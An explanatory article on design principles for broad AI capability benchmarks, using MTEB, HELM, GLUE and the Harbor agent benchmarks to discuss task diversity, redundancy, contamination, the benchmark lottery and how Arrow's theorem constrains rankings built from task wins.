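# Design principles for broad capability benchmarks: diversity, simplicity, extensibility and reproducibility

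## What is a broad capability benchmark, and what do the four principles ask of it?

A broad capability benchmark is a fixed collection of tests that researchers use to compare AI models across many kinds of work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that organisations considering AI use them to judge whether it can automate particular jobs. Most broad benchmarks score models automatically. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards agency NIST suggested that this may suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It also wrote that consistent practices for making such evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

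The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a useful case for studying those practices because its builders set out four principles in 2022: diversity, simplicity, extensibility and reproducibility. More than 170 people have since contributed to the project, and its maintainers have learned the drawbacks of following some of the principles.

MTEB tests embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines use these vectors to match queries with documents, and analysts use them to sort large collections of text into groups.

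### One task from input to score

One of MTEB's tasks, Banking77, consists of questions from customers of an online bank, each labeled with one of 77 intents. The question "What currencies is an exchange rate calculated in?" has the label "exchange_rate". The embedding model receives 10,003 training questions and 3,080 test questions and returns a vector for each. The evaluation software then fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the training vectors and their labels. This classifier predicts an intent for every test question, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The embedding model is not trained during the test, so the score depends on how well its vectors already separate the intents.

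Guessing at random among 77 intents would give about 1.3%. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) reported 67.05% for Komninos, an older model that looks up a fixed vector for each word and ignores context. BERT, which takes context into account, scored lower, at 63.41%. SGPT-5.8B-msmarco, which has billions of parameters, reached 84.49%.

Banking77 has the parts every task needs: a dataset, an instruction about what to do with it, a scoring rule and a metric (here accuracy). A benchmark, or suite, is a fixed collection of such tasks with rules for running and scoring models on them. An evaluation framework is the software that loads the tasks, runs the models and computes the scores. MTEB's framework is a Python package called mteb. Hugging Face's *MTEB* (2022), the launch post from the company that hosts the data, includes a few lines of code that run Komninos on Banking77. The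 user names the model and the task, and the package writes a results file with the accuracy, 66.77%, and an identifier for the exact state of the dataset. The paper's figure for the same model and task is about 0.3 points higher. This small gap is a reason to treat a score as the result of one run with particular versions of the data and code.

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models, usually by an aggregate score, which is one number or rank that summarises each model's results over all tasks. MTEB's original aggregate score was a plain average over datasets.

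### Why suites replaced single tests

Before MTEB, researchers often judged embedding models on semantic textual similarity. These tests use pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity in meaning, typically from 0 to 5. For example, "You do not need to worry" and "you don't have to worry" get a 5, while "then the captain was gone" and "then the captain came back" get 0.8. A model does well if ranking the pairs by the similarity of their vectors gives roughly the same order as the human ratings.

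A model can do well on similarity tests and still do poorly at search. In the 2022 results, the supervised version of SimCSE beat another model, Contriever, on similarity by 79.12 to 76.51. On retrieval, which means finding the relevant documents for a query, SimCSE scored 21.82 and Contriever 41.88. A company that chose between them by similarity score would have picked the model with about half the retrieval score. One likely reason for the gap is that similarity tests compare two texts of the same kind, whereas retrieval usually matches a short query to a long document. SimCSE's developers had tested it only on similarity and classification, so nobody could have learned from their results that it was weak at retrieval.

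Separate tests also made models hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that the 30 language models they studied had previously published results for an average of 17.9% of HELM's 16 core test scenarios. The original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no dataset in common. Teams that used the same dataset often ran it differently, and changing the prompt alone could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

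Researchers built benchmark suites in response. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018) packaged the usual tests of sentence embeddings into one toolkit with fixed settings. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English language-understanding tasks that any type of model could attempt. Within just over a year, the best GLUE score (88.4) had passed the estimate for non-expert humans (87.1), and *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) kept the two hardest tasks and replaced the rest. *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 search datasets from nine kinds of retrieval. BIG-bench and HELM, both from 2022, extended the approach to large collections of tests for general language models.

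Broad benchmarks can be read as measuring more than they test. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observed that GLUE and SuperGLUE had come to be treated as "a general marker of progress" in language research, although GLUE has only nine tasks and SuperGLUE eight, all in English. HELM's builders tried to guard against this problem by first listing what they would like to test and then stating which parts of the list they had left out.

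### The four principles as MTEB's builders stated them

Most of MTEB's principles were not new. Thakur and colleagues had already stressed diversity, made BEIR work with every type of retrieval method and promised that others could easily add datasets. Muennighoff and colleagues combined these aims in one list and added versioning.

In the paper, diversity is about "the usability of embedding models in various use cases". A designer who accepts this has to start with what people do with a model, then look for datasets that represent it. The 2022 release had 58 datasets in eight task types (the paper calls the types themselves "tasks"). Ten datasets were multilingual, the release covered 112 languages, and the texts ranged from single sentences to paragraphs. The principle sets no threshold for variety, and the spread was uneven, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. The English average included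 15 retrieval datasets and only one for summarisation, so it was weighted heavily towards retrieval.

Simplicity meant "a simple API for plugging in any model", an API being the set of commands through which one program uses another. The model has to accept a list of texts and return one vector for each, "with a consistent shape". The benchmark's designer handles the rest, such as training the classifier, forming the clusters and ranking the documents. According to the paper, adding a model took fewer than ten lines of code, and the same interface worked for both downloadable models and commercial ones accessed over the internet. But the interface excludes some systems that BEIR could rank, such as those that match keywords or read the query and the document together, because they do not produce one vector per text.

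To extend the benchmark, someone with a new dataset for an existing task type could add it "via a single file" that specified the task and the name of the uploaded data. A new task type took more work because it needed one program to load the data and another to do the scoring. The designer therefore has to keep loading, scoring and model code separate, so that a newcomer can change one without touching the others. The builders also invited contributions of datasets, tasks and metrics through pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code), which someone has to review.

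Muennighoff and colleagues sought reproducibility through "versioning at a dataset and software level". This requires the designer to give each version of the data and code its own identifier and record which versions produced a score. They also published the result files behind their paper. Their statement of the principle did not mention the model's version, which matters when a company can change a commercial model without changing its name.

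The four principles don't cover whether the tasks are correct, how hard they are or what they cost to run. They also don't cover contamination, the presence of test material or closely related data in a model's training data. The builders had noticed this problem on one reranking task, where two families of small models did far better than bigger ones, probably because parts of the dataset had been in their training data. They didn't account for such overlap in the paper because they expected averaging over enough datasets to make its effect insignificant. That is reasonable if a few datasets leak by accident, but not if developers train on many of a benchmark's datasets, because then the average rises too.

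### How later projects changed the list

Three years later, *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) listed five concerns: reproducibility, usability, extensibility, integrity and relevance. These are concerns about maintaining a benchmark, which partly explains why the list no longer includes diversity under that name. By then, offshoots of MTEB covered more than 250 languages, as well as chemistry and images.

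Reproducibility still meant that others could replicate a result, but the maintainers now tracked the model's version along with the data and the code. A broader principle, usability, replaced simplicity. It should be efficient both to run a model and to present the comparison to a reader who wants to choose one. The maintainers had also found that some models needed more than a list of texts as input. E5 models, for example, take a short prefix that marks each text as a query or a passage. BGE models scored well below their developers' reported results until the maintainers added support for prefixes.

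The extensibility principle came to require that new tasks, languages and kinds of data not disrupt what already works. The maintainers had learned this from complaints during the expansion to more languages, when they sometimes put incompatible changes into minor releases, which confused and frustrated frequent users.

Integrity was the largest addition. It requires scores to reflect real generalisation, free from contamination, which reverses the 2022 decision to ignore overlap. Chung and colleagues reported that the highest-ranking models on the older English version of MTEB had reached their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data. Relevance, the other new principle, means that maintainers should keep up with current research problems. A fixed collection of tasks cannot do that, so relevance is in some tension with keeping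 scores comparable.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different list of principles for testing agents, which are language models that use tools and work through a problem over many steps. Its small suite, Harbor-Index, is built around compactness, diversity, difficulty and quality. Each task is a single problem with an instruction, a computing environment, a solution and tests that check the agent's work. Running one task is far more expensive than embedding a sentence.

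They added compactness to reduce cost, after spending more than $300,000 on computing to run eight models on 54 benchmarks. Harbor-Index has 82 tasks. They added difficulty to avoid saturation, where the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The leading models already scored above 90% on 13 of the 54 benchmarks. On Harbor-Index, the best combination in the published evaluation, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 28.0% of the tasks.

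Quality matters because a low score can result from a broken test. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In one programming task, the tests required specific wording in log messages that was not specified in the instruction, so a correct solution would fail. A designer who selects only for difficulty will collect such tasks because nobody can solve them.

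Difficulty and quality are older concerns that MTEB's list left out. SuperGLUE required tasks to be beyond the systems of the day but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, and it aimed for automatic metrics that agreed with human judgement. In the Harbor project, simplicity and extensibility moved into the underlying software, where a developer connects each agent once and each benchmark once instead of writing separate code for every pair.

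Official guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) differs again, with three principles for designing a test procedure: comparability, external validity (test conditions should resemble real use) and cost control. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote this best-practice document for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It lists diversity as one mark of a good benchmark, because varied test items are less likely to share a quirk that distorts the result. It also warns that automatic scoring favours abilities a machine can easily mark. A suite can therefore contain hundreds of tasks and still leave out abilities that are hard to score automatically.

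### Where the principles conflict

The later lists differ partly because their authors were building different things, and partly because following one principle can make it harder to follow another or to provide something else that users want from a benchmark.

| Principle | What it conflicts with | How the conflict arises |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Stable rankings and low cost | Varied tasks may disagree about which model is better, so the overall order can depend on the choice of tasks. Every added task also costs money to run on every model. |
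| Simplicity | Fair treatment of unusual models | A minimal interface can leave out prefixes, prompts or settings that a model needs. BGE models scored too low on MTEB for this reason. |
| Extensibility | Quality and comparability | More contributions mean more chances of a faulty task, and a changed collection gives averages that readers cannot set beside the old ones. |
| Open reproducibility | Protection against contamination | Anyone who can download the test data to check a score can also train a model on it. |

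## How is a diverse set of tasks chosen, and how can its diversity be checked?

A designer can start from existing datasets and sort them into types, as in MTEB, or start from the uses and look for datasets to represent them, as in HELM.

### Collecting datasets that already exist

Muennighoff and colleagues took many of their datasets from earlier collections, including BEIR for retrieval and the yearly SemEval competitions for textual similarity. They sorted the datasets into eight task types. The table gives the number of English datasets in each type and the model with the best average score in 2022.

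| Task type | What the test requires | English datasets | Best model in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Predict the label of a text | 12 | ST5-XXL (73.42) |
| Clustering | Sort texts into groups | 11 | ST5-XXL (43.71) |
| Pair classification | Decide whether two texts are duplicates or paraphrases | 3 | GTR-XL (86.13) |
| Reranking | Order a short list of texts by relevance to a query | 4 | MPNet (59.36) |
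| Retrieval | Find relevant documents in a large collection | 15 | SGPT-5.8B-msmarco (50.25) |
| Semantic textual similarity | Estimate how close two sentences are in meaning | 10 | ST5-XXL (82.63) |
| Summarisation | Judge machine-written summaries by their closeness to human ones | 1 | MPNet-multilingual (31.57) |
| Bitext mining | Match sentences with their translations | None | LaBSE (strongest across languages) |

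The types use different metrics, so a score of 50 for retrieval is not worse than a score of 73 for classification.

The builders varied text length by including several clustering datasets in two versions, one with titles only and one with titles and content. This shows how models perform on longer texts, but it also counts the same material twice.

Starting from available data is quick, and researchers already know how to run the tests, but coverage depends on what other people happened to build. MTEB, for example, included 112 languages, but all ten of its multilingual datasets were for bitext mining, classification or similarity. Someone looking for a Hindi search model would have found no Hindi retrieval score, even though Hindi was one of the languages included.

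### Mapping the uses first

Liang and colleagues called each possible use of a language model a scenario and described it by its task, domain and language. They divided the domain into the kind of text, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. Their examples include answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English and detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

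Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) listed the standard tasks in each subject area of ACL 2022, a major language-technology conference. It removed those that English text-only models could not attempt, such as translation and image captioning. From the rest it kept the tasks it judged users would meet directly: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. It added a mixed group of text classification tasks to represent less common uses. It left out natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because few applications consist of such tasks, although GLUE had relied heavily on them.

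The builders had far too many combinations of task, domain and language to test them all, so they tried to cover each of the three separately. They acknowledged that this could miss important combinations. For example, a benchmark might include a toxicity task and text by members of a marginalised group, but never test toxicity detection on that group's writing.

HELM has 16 core scenarios, nine of them question answering. It uses six kinds of metric besides accuracy, including calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), fairness and efficiency, and reports results for 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and metric. HELM ran all its models under the same conditions, which raised the share of core scenarios each model had been tested on to an average of 96.0%.

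Because they had a map, they could identify what was missing. They had no data on how models performed for writers of different ages or economic backgrounds, and little on very recent or historical text. They covered only English. For African American English and several national varieties, they measured only how well models predicted text, which does not show whether a model can answer a question written in that variety. They also lacked metrics for user experience and for whether a model can show where its information came from.

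A list of tasks drawn from a conference programme has gaps, because the programme reflects what researchers study. Liang and colleagues pointed out that commercial products had already introduced uses that the field had not examined, and that people can't think of some tasks until the technology exists. They left dialogue to a companion project, and their paper appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

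### Widening MTEB's languages and domains

In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. They used an open collaboration to gather more than 500 tasks in ten categories and over 250 languages. The texts included fiction, social media posts, medical writing and programming documentation. Some of the new tasks required models to find computer code, search long documents or follow instructions.

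They then defined the scope of several smaller benchmarks and selected tasks from this pool for each. For the main multilingual benchmark, they began with 550 tasks. They dropped machine-translated datasets, datasets with unclear licences and highly specialised ones such as code retrieval, which left 343. Next they repeatedly removed the task whose scores they could best predict from scores on the others, but kept any task whose removal would leave a language without a test in that task category. This left 131 tasks. Speakers of the relevant languages reviewed these where possible.

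The exception matters because a task in a small language may rank the models the same way as a task in a larger language, and a purely statistical selection would then remove it as redundant. Speakers of the small language could not tell from the benchmark whether the best model works well enough for them, since all the models can score lower in that language without changing rank.

Wider coverage also changed which model a reader would choose based on the results. In 2022, models with billions of parameters led on most MTEB tasks. On the new multilingual benchmark, the best publicly available model was multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which has 560 million parameters, though larger models still led in some languages and task categories.

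### Checking whether the texts differ

Counts of tasks and languages measure only part of a benchmark's diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, use a definition with three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread across them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. MTEB has a fair variety of task types, but its balance is poor because it has far more datasets for retrieval than for summarisation.

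Muennighoff and colleagues examined something close to disparity by mapping the similarity of their datasets. They took 100 samples from each dataset, turned them into vectors with the embedding model ST5-XXL and averaged the vectors. Then they calculated the cosine similarity between the averages, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. FEVER and ClimateFEVER, two retrieval datasets, scored 1 because they use the same document collection. Scientific datasets also resembled one another across task types, including SciFact (retrieval), SciDocsRR (reranking) and ArxivClustering (clustering).

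This check can reveal shared material that a count of 58 datasets would not show. It is little help in judging whether the datasets test the same ability. For example, finding a paper that supports a scientific claim is a different problem from sorting papers into fields, even if the papers are alike. Averaging also discards the spread of topics within a dataset, so two datasets with quite different contents can have similar averages.

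Su and colleagues also show that a plausible diversity measure computed from vectors may fail to track the kind of diversity a designer cares about. They tested 21 such measures on artificial data and Wikipedia texts, changing one of three components of diversity at a time. The most common measure, the average distance between all pairs of texts, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Graph entropy did best overall, and disparity was the hardest component to detect. These measures score diversity within one collection, whereas MTEB's map compares collections, so the results don't apply directly to the map.

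A benchmark's tasks can have similar formats even when their texts vary. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) points out that seven of the eight GLUE tasks it considers require a model to relate two or more pieces of text. This favours model designs that can compare the pieces directly while processing them, a bias that a map of the topics would not show.

### Checking whether models rank differently

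A second check is to compare how the tasks rank models. If two tasks always rank them in the same order, one of the tasks adds little to a comparison. In MTEB's 2022 results, five different models each led at least one of the seven English task types. SimCSE, for example, did well on similarity but poorly on retrieval.

In the GTR and ST5 models, the purpose of the training mattered more than size on retrieval and similarity tasks. Both families come in four sizes and use part of the same Google model, T5. They differ only in the data for the last stage of training, where GTR's developers concentrated on search and ST5's on similarity. The smallest GTR model beat the largest ST5 model on retrieval (44.67 to 42.24), and the smallest ST5 model beat the largest GTR model on similarity (81.14 to 78.38).

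An overall average conceals this. ST5-XXL had the highest average across all 56 English datasets, at 59.51, but ten models scored higher on retrieval.

The gaps between GTR and ST5 are stronger evidence than the number of different winners because they hold at every model size. ST5-XXL led MPNet on clustering by only 0.02 points, and GTR-XL led GTR-XXL on pair classification by only 0.01, so a slightly different sample of texts could have reversed either result.

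### Looking for redundancy in the scores

With enough models and benchmarks, researchers can look for redundancy across the whole table of scores. Shi and colleagues did this for agents in their 2026 Harbor study. They ran each of eight models in two agent harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and run it step by step. One was Terminus-2, which works with models from any company, and the other was the model developer's own harness. This gave 16 configurations, each scored on 54 benchmarks.

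They analysed the table with principal component analysis, which finds how few numbers can summarise many. Suppose three models score 20, 50 and 80 on one benchmark and 30, 50 and 70 on another. The models are in the same order with the same relative spacing on both, so one number per model is enough to reproduce both columns. The method finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. This combination is called the first component, and here it captures all of the variation. If a fourth model scored 80 on the first benchmark and 30 on the second, one number per model would no longer be enough, and the method would add a second component to capture the remaining variation.

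In the Harbor table, the first component captured 67.1% of the variation. Shi and colleagues interpret it as general capability, meaning that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. The second component captured 10.1% and completely separated the Terminus-2 runs from those with the companies' own software. No other component reached 6%. When the researchers looked only at the Terminus-2 runs, the first component's share rose to 73.7%.

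They also asked how many benchmarks would be enough to approximate the rankings on all 54. They compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they have no relation. They started with CodePDE, which had the weakest average correlation with the rest, and at each step added the benchmark least correlated with those already chosen (greedy selection). After 12 benchmarks, each of the other 42 had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the chosen ones. The 12 included hard benchmarks, such as CodePDE (mean score 0.36), and easy ones, such as StrongReject (0.92), so a designer can't assume that a hard benchmark will add new information.

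A correlation of 0.7 is a loose standard, though. With 16 configurations, the leader on one benchmark could rank 14th on another while the others stayed in the same relative order, and the correlation would still be about 0.73. The 12 benchmarks may therefore reproduce the broad division between strong and weak systems without identifying the best one for a particular job.

Some of the 12 may also look distinctive because their scores are noisy. Of the 12, CodePDE has only five tasks and SLDBench has eight. A ranking based on so few tasks can differ from the others by chance, which makes greedy selection more likely to pick that benchmark.

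A separate test gives better evidence that some benchmarks are distinctive. Shi and colleagues hid half of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Their typical error was 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.117 when they guessed each benchmark's average. HumanEvalFix, a code-repair benchmark, was almost perfectly predictable. ResearchCodeBench, which tests whether agents can implement methods from research papers, had the largest typical error, 0.221. It has 212 tasks, so the error is less likely to come from a small sample. FinanceAgent, which tests financial research, had the second largest, 0.202.

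Part of the redundancy also comes from averaging. When the researchers analysed 5,896 individual tasks instead of benchmark scores, the first component captured only 32.0% of the variation. They concluded that individual tasks contain differences that a single ranking misses. That is probably true, but some of the extra variation must be chance, because each configuration attempted each task only three times. (Redundancy also occurs inside single benchmarks, which matters for cutting costs.)

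### What eight models can show

The Harbor result depends heavily on which models were included. All eight came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company had both stronger and weaker versions in the sample. OpenAI's three, for example, ranged from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.4. Such a sample tends to produce one dominant factor because the stronger version usually wins on most benchmarks. The study can't show whether the same factor would dominate among the best models from ten companies, or among models built for law or biology. Counting 16 configurations doesn't remove the problem, since they are the same eight models, each appearing twice. Shi and colleagues wrote that their findings do not cover all models and agent designs.

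MTEB seemed to show the opposite partly because it tested a different mix of models. Its 2022 sample included models trained for search, for similarity and for matching translations, so their strengths differed by task. Harbor's models were all general-purpose systems.

The two findings can both be true, because one factor can account for most of the variation in scores while the best model still changes from task to task. MTEB's scores rose strongly with model size, which is the kind of shared factor that Harbor found. That factor could be enough to choose between a very small and a very large model, but choosing between two strong models would require the results for the task in question.

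*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how much models' strengths vary between nine agent benchmarks, using a statistical model that gives each source of variation a standard deviation. The standard deviation was 0.52 for strengths specific to a model and a benchmark, 2.45 for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, and 2.41 for those between tasks within a benchmark. Models therefore had particular strengths, but much more of the variation came from how hard the tests were. A test that is equally hard for all models does not help rank them, so a benchmark can collect many results and still provide little evidence about which model is better.

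Redundancy therefore depends on both the benchmarks and the models tested. Two coding benchmarks that give similar results for today's models may give different results once a company releases a model with unusual strengths. A designer who removes one of them should repeat the analysis when new kinds of model appear.

### Can a finite suite stand for general ability?

These checks only compare tasks already in the benchmark, so they can't find an ability that the benchmark leaves out. Some critics think this problem has no solution.

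Raji and colleagues made this argument in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has arbitrary rooms, such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

According to one critique, a real test of general ability would need tasks chosen systematically, for example from a theory of what the ability consists of, but benchmark builders tend to use "samples of convenience". GLUE's builders collected 30 task proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then rejected many for practical reasons, such as licences, complicated formats or scores that were already too high. The final set had no test of pragmatics, the study of how context changes what a sentence means.

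In their view, adding tasks would not solve the problem. Understanding language also requires knowledge of the world, and a test of that knowledge has no natural end point. Every dataset comes from a particular place and time, so a high score on GLUE is not evidence about language in general.

Raji and colleagues objected to the claims people make with benchmarks, not to benchmarks themselves. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft wrote that its DeBERTa model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE marked "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues recommended benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context, together with other methods such as audits, error analysis and deliberately difficult test cases. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) repeats their central point for newer systems, that a fixed benchmark cannot represent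 everything people use a language model for.

The best evidence against a sweeping version of this objection is that scores on some tasks predict scores on others. A suite doesn't need to include every task if a sample predicts the rest well. Harbor's researchers almost halved their typical prediction error by using scores on other benchmarks. However, all 54 of their benchmarks have tasks that a program or another model can score, so the result doesn't show that such scores predict how well an agent would advise a grieving customer or manage a project for a year. Even within the 54, predictions for financial research were poor. A finite suite can therefore support some conclusions about untested tasks, but the evidence weakens as those tasks become less like the tested ones.

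### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues raised a different problem, which they called the benchmark lottery. Even if everyone agrees on the general area a benchmark should cover, the winner can depend on which tasks the designers happened to include.

One study took 55 models with scores on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and recalculated their ranking for different subsets of the tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different rankings of the top three models.

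They found similar effects in other benchmarks. VTAB tests image models on 19 tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tasks about the structure of a scene. The best of 32 models depended on the category. In Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the best overall score was not the best on any of the five tasks they listed. In a collection of 46 Atari games for testing learning methods, the ranking on a single game had an average correlation of only about 0.49 with the overall ranking.

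The word "lottery" exaggerates the role of chance in one respect. Only six of the 55 SuperGLUE models ever came first when four tasks were used, so no choice of four tasks would have made any of the other 49 win. Many of the models were also variations on the same basic design, and small changes can reorder models that are nearly equal. This is still a serious problem, because researchers often claim progress based on such small differences.

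Dehghani and colleagues were also concerned that once a benchmark becomes popular, reviewers ask for results on it and researchers put more work into the types of model that do well. A different but equally reasonable set of tasks might have encouraged other designs. They noted that averaging scores across tasks rewards models that are fairly good at everything, although a user may need one that is excellent at a single task.

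*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, a 2026 paper on choosing datasets, acknowledges that modest changes to a set of tasks can change the winner. It therefore looks for small sets that preserve the ranking from a larger one. A smaller set can take less compute to run, but it inherits any bias in how the larger set was chosen.

### Does it help to state the scope and report every task?

A designer can answer both objections by claiming less: stating in the documentation what the benchmark covers and leaves out, and reporting results for each task so that readers can give more weight to the tasks they care about. Liang and colleagues took this approach. They published a table of each model's results by scenario and metric, and did not combine them into a single score because they did not believe that any one way of doing so would suit every user.

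Detailed results do help a reader with a specific use in mind. HELM's most accurate model overall was OpenAI's text-davinci-002, but it scored only 40.8% at classifying whether a study belonged in a systematic review, while several other models scored 97.5%. A research group automating this step would have chosen poorly if it had followed the overall result. In MTEB, a company building a search engine could use the retrieval scores to choose SGPT-5.8B-msmarco over ST5-XXL, which had the highest overall average.

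But the name of a task type may not accurately describe every dataset in it. On QuoraRetrieval, where both the queries and the documents are questions, the version of SGPT-5.8B trained for similarity beat the version trained for search. A company that wanted to find duplicate questions would therefore need to check scores on this dataset, not just the retrieval average.

HELM has the same problem with sentiment analysis, for which its only dataset consists of English film reviews. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) still praises HELM as well ahead of normal practice and notes that its builders openly describe many of its gaps. HELM has only one sentiment dataset partly because it also uses carefully altered versions of test items to check whether models are easily misled, and these take a long time to write. The resulting test is detailed but narrow, so a bank that wants to analyse the sentiment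 of customer complaints would learn little from the score.

There is also a limit to how much detail people will use. HELM has up to 112 core results per model and acknowledges that this could overwhelm readers. It accepts that single numbers are useful for making decisions, and its own summary compares models by how often each one beat the others. If a benchmark's designers do not produce an overall ranking, other people will produce one from the detailed results, and they may leave out the statement of scope.

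Stating the scope and reporting every task is therefore a good answer to the benchmark lottery for readers who can find a task close to their own. It drops the claim to measure general ability, which Raji and colleagues criticised, rather than defending it. Readers whose use is missing from the benchmark will still have to build their own test.

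## Does a more diverse benchmark give a less stable ranking?

Even when designers publish every task result, most readers look for an overall ranking. If every task ranks the models in the same order, any sensible way of combining the results gives that order. Otherwise, the overall ranking can depend on the method, the weight of each task and sometimes which other models are in the table.

### Averaging scores and counting wins

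*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which average the scores, from ordinal ones, which use only the order of the models on each task. MTEB's original leaderboard was cardinal, while HELM's summary uses an ordinal measure called the mean win rate. A model's mean win rate is the share of tasks on which it beats another model, averaged over all the other models.

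Averaging scores and counting task wins can rank models differently. Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 50 on three tasks, and model B scores 60, 55 and 55. A has the higher average (63.3 to 56.7), but B scores higher on two of the three tasks.

Averaging scores makes sense if ten points are worth about the same on every task. That is doubtful when the tasks use different metrics, or when ten points are much easier to gain on one task than on another. A task with widely spread scores also has more influence on the average than one where models score about the same. Counting wins avoids this problem but ignores their size, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30.

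Averages remain common, partly because they are easy to explain. In *Average Column*, a discussion thread about Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, DaytonaPhil called the leaderboard's average "statistically invalid" and asked for its removal. The maintainers kept it, replying that they wanted to average over capabilities and so treated each task as one block, however many questions it had. Weighting tasks equally is defensible, but it is not the only option. Even HELM's developers have since used averages. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) names the model with the highest mean score as the leader. That model also came first on six of the individual tests, so the method probably made little difference to first place.

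### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. This allows them to use a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In their version, no ordinal benchmark can satisfy all of these conditions:

- Non-dictatorship: no single task always determines the overall order, whatever the other tasks show.
- Pareto efficiency: if one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
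- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two, so adding or removing a third model cannot change it.
- Universality: the method produces a ranking for every possible combination of task rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

The proof shows that any method with the last three properties must have a dictator. Call a group of tasks decisive if the overall ranking always follows the group when its tasks agree. The full set of tasks is decisive by Pareto efficiency. Split any decisive group into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks three models in the order x, y, z, the second part ranks them z, x, y, and all tasks outside the group rank them y, z, x. Both parts put x above y, so the overall ranking does too. It must then put x above z or z above y, since otherwise y would be at least level with x.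 But only the first part has x above z, and only the second has z above y. The overall ranking therefore agrees with one part on a pair of models that all the other tasks rank the opposite way. Independence and a further step show that the overall ranking follows this part on every pair of models, so this smaller group is also decisive. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive task, which is the dictator.

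The theorem shows that a designer who ranks models by wins has to give up one of the four conditions, and mean win rate violates independence. The theorem doesn't show how often this will cause problems in a real benchmark, and it doesn't apply to averages, which use more information than the order of the models.

### How a fourth model can change the order of the first two

Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models and nine tasks. From best to worst, four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks and model 3 on four, which gives it ten wins. Model 2 beats model 1 on three tasks and model 3 on seven, which also gives it ten. Model 3 has seven wins, so models 1 and 2 tie for first place.

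If a fourth model is added that ranks directly below model 2 on every task, the first three models keep their order on each task, but their totals change.

| Model | Wins among the first three | Wins over model 4 | Total wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 16/36 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 19/36 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 9/36 |
| 4 | – | – | 10 | 10/36 |

Model 2 now leads because it beats the newcomer on all nine tasks, while model 1 beats it on only six. (The paper gives model 1's new win rate as 17/36, but the rankings give 16/36. The conclusion is the same.)

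Model 4 behaves like a slightly weaker version of model 2. Companies often release a model in several sizes, so this could easily happen on a real leaderboard. A developer could improve a model's position by submitting a worse copy of it. Ranking models by their average score would avoid this problem, because a model's average doesn't depend on the other models.

### Measuring diversity and sensitivity

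To find out how serious such problems are, Zhang and Hardt defined two measures. Ranking diversity measures how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over all tasks. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

Diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

The part after the minus sign is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. Diversity is 0 when all tasks rank the models identically, which puts the totals as far apart as possible, and 1 when the disagreements cancel out and the totals are equal. In the example with three models, the totals are 17, 17 and 20, which average 18. S is therefore 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and diversity is 1 − 72/1,944, or about 0.96.

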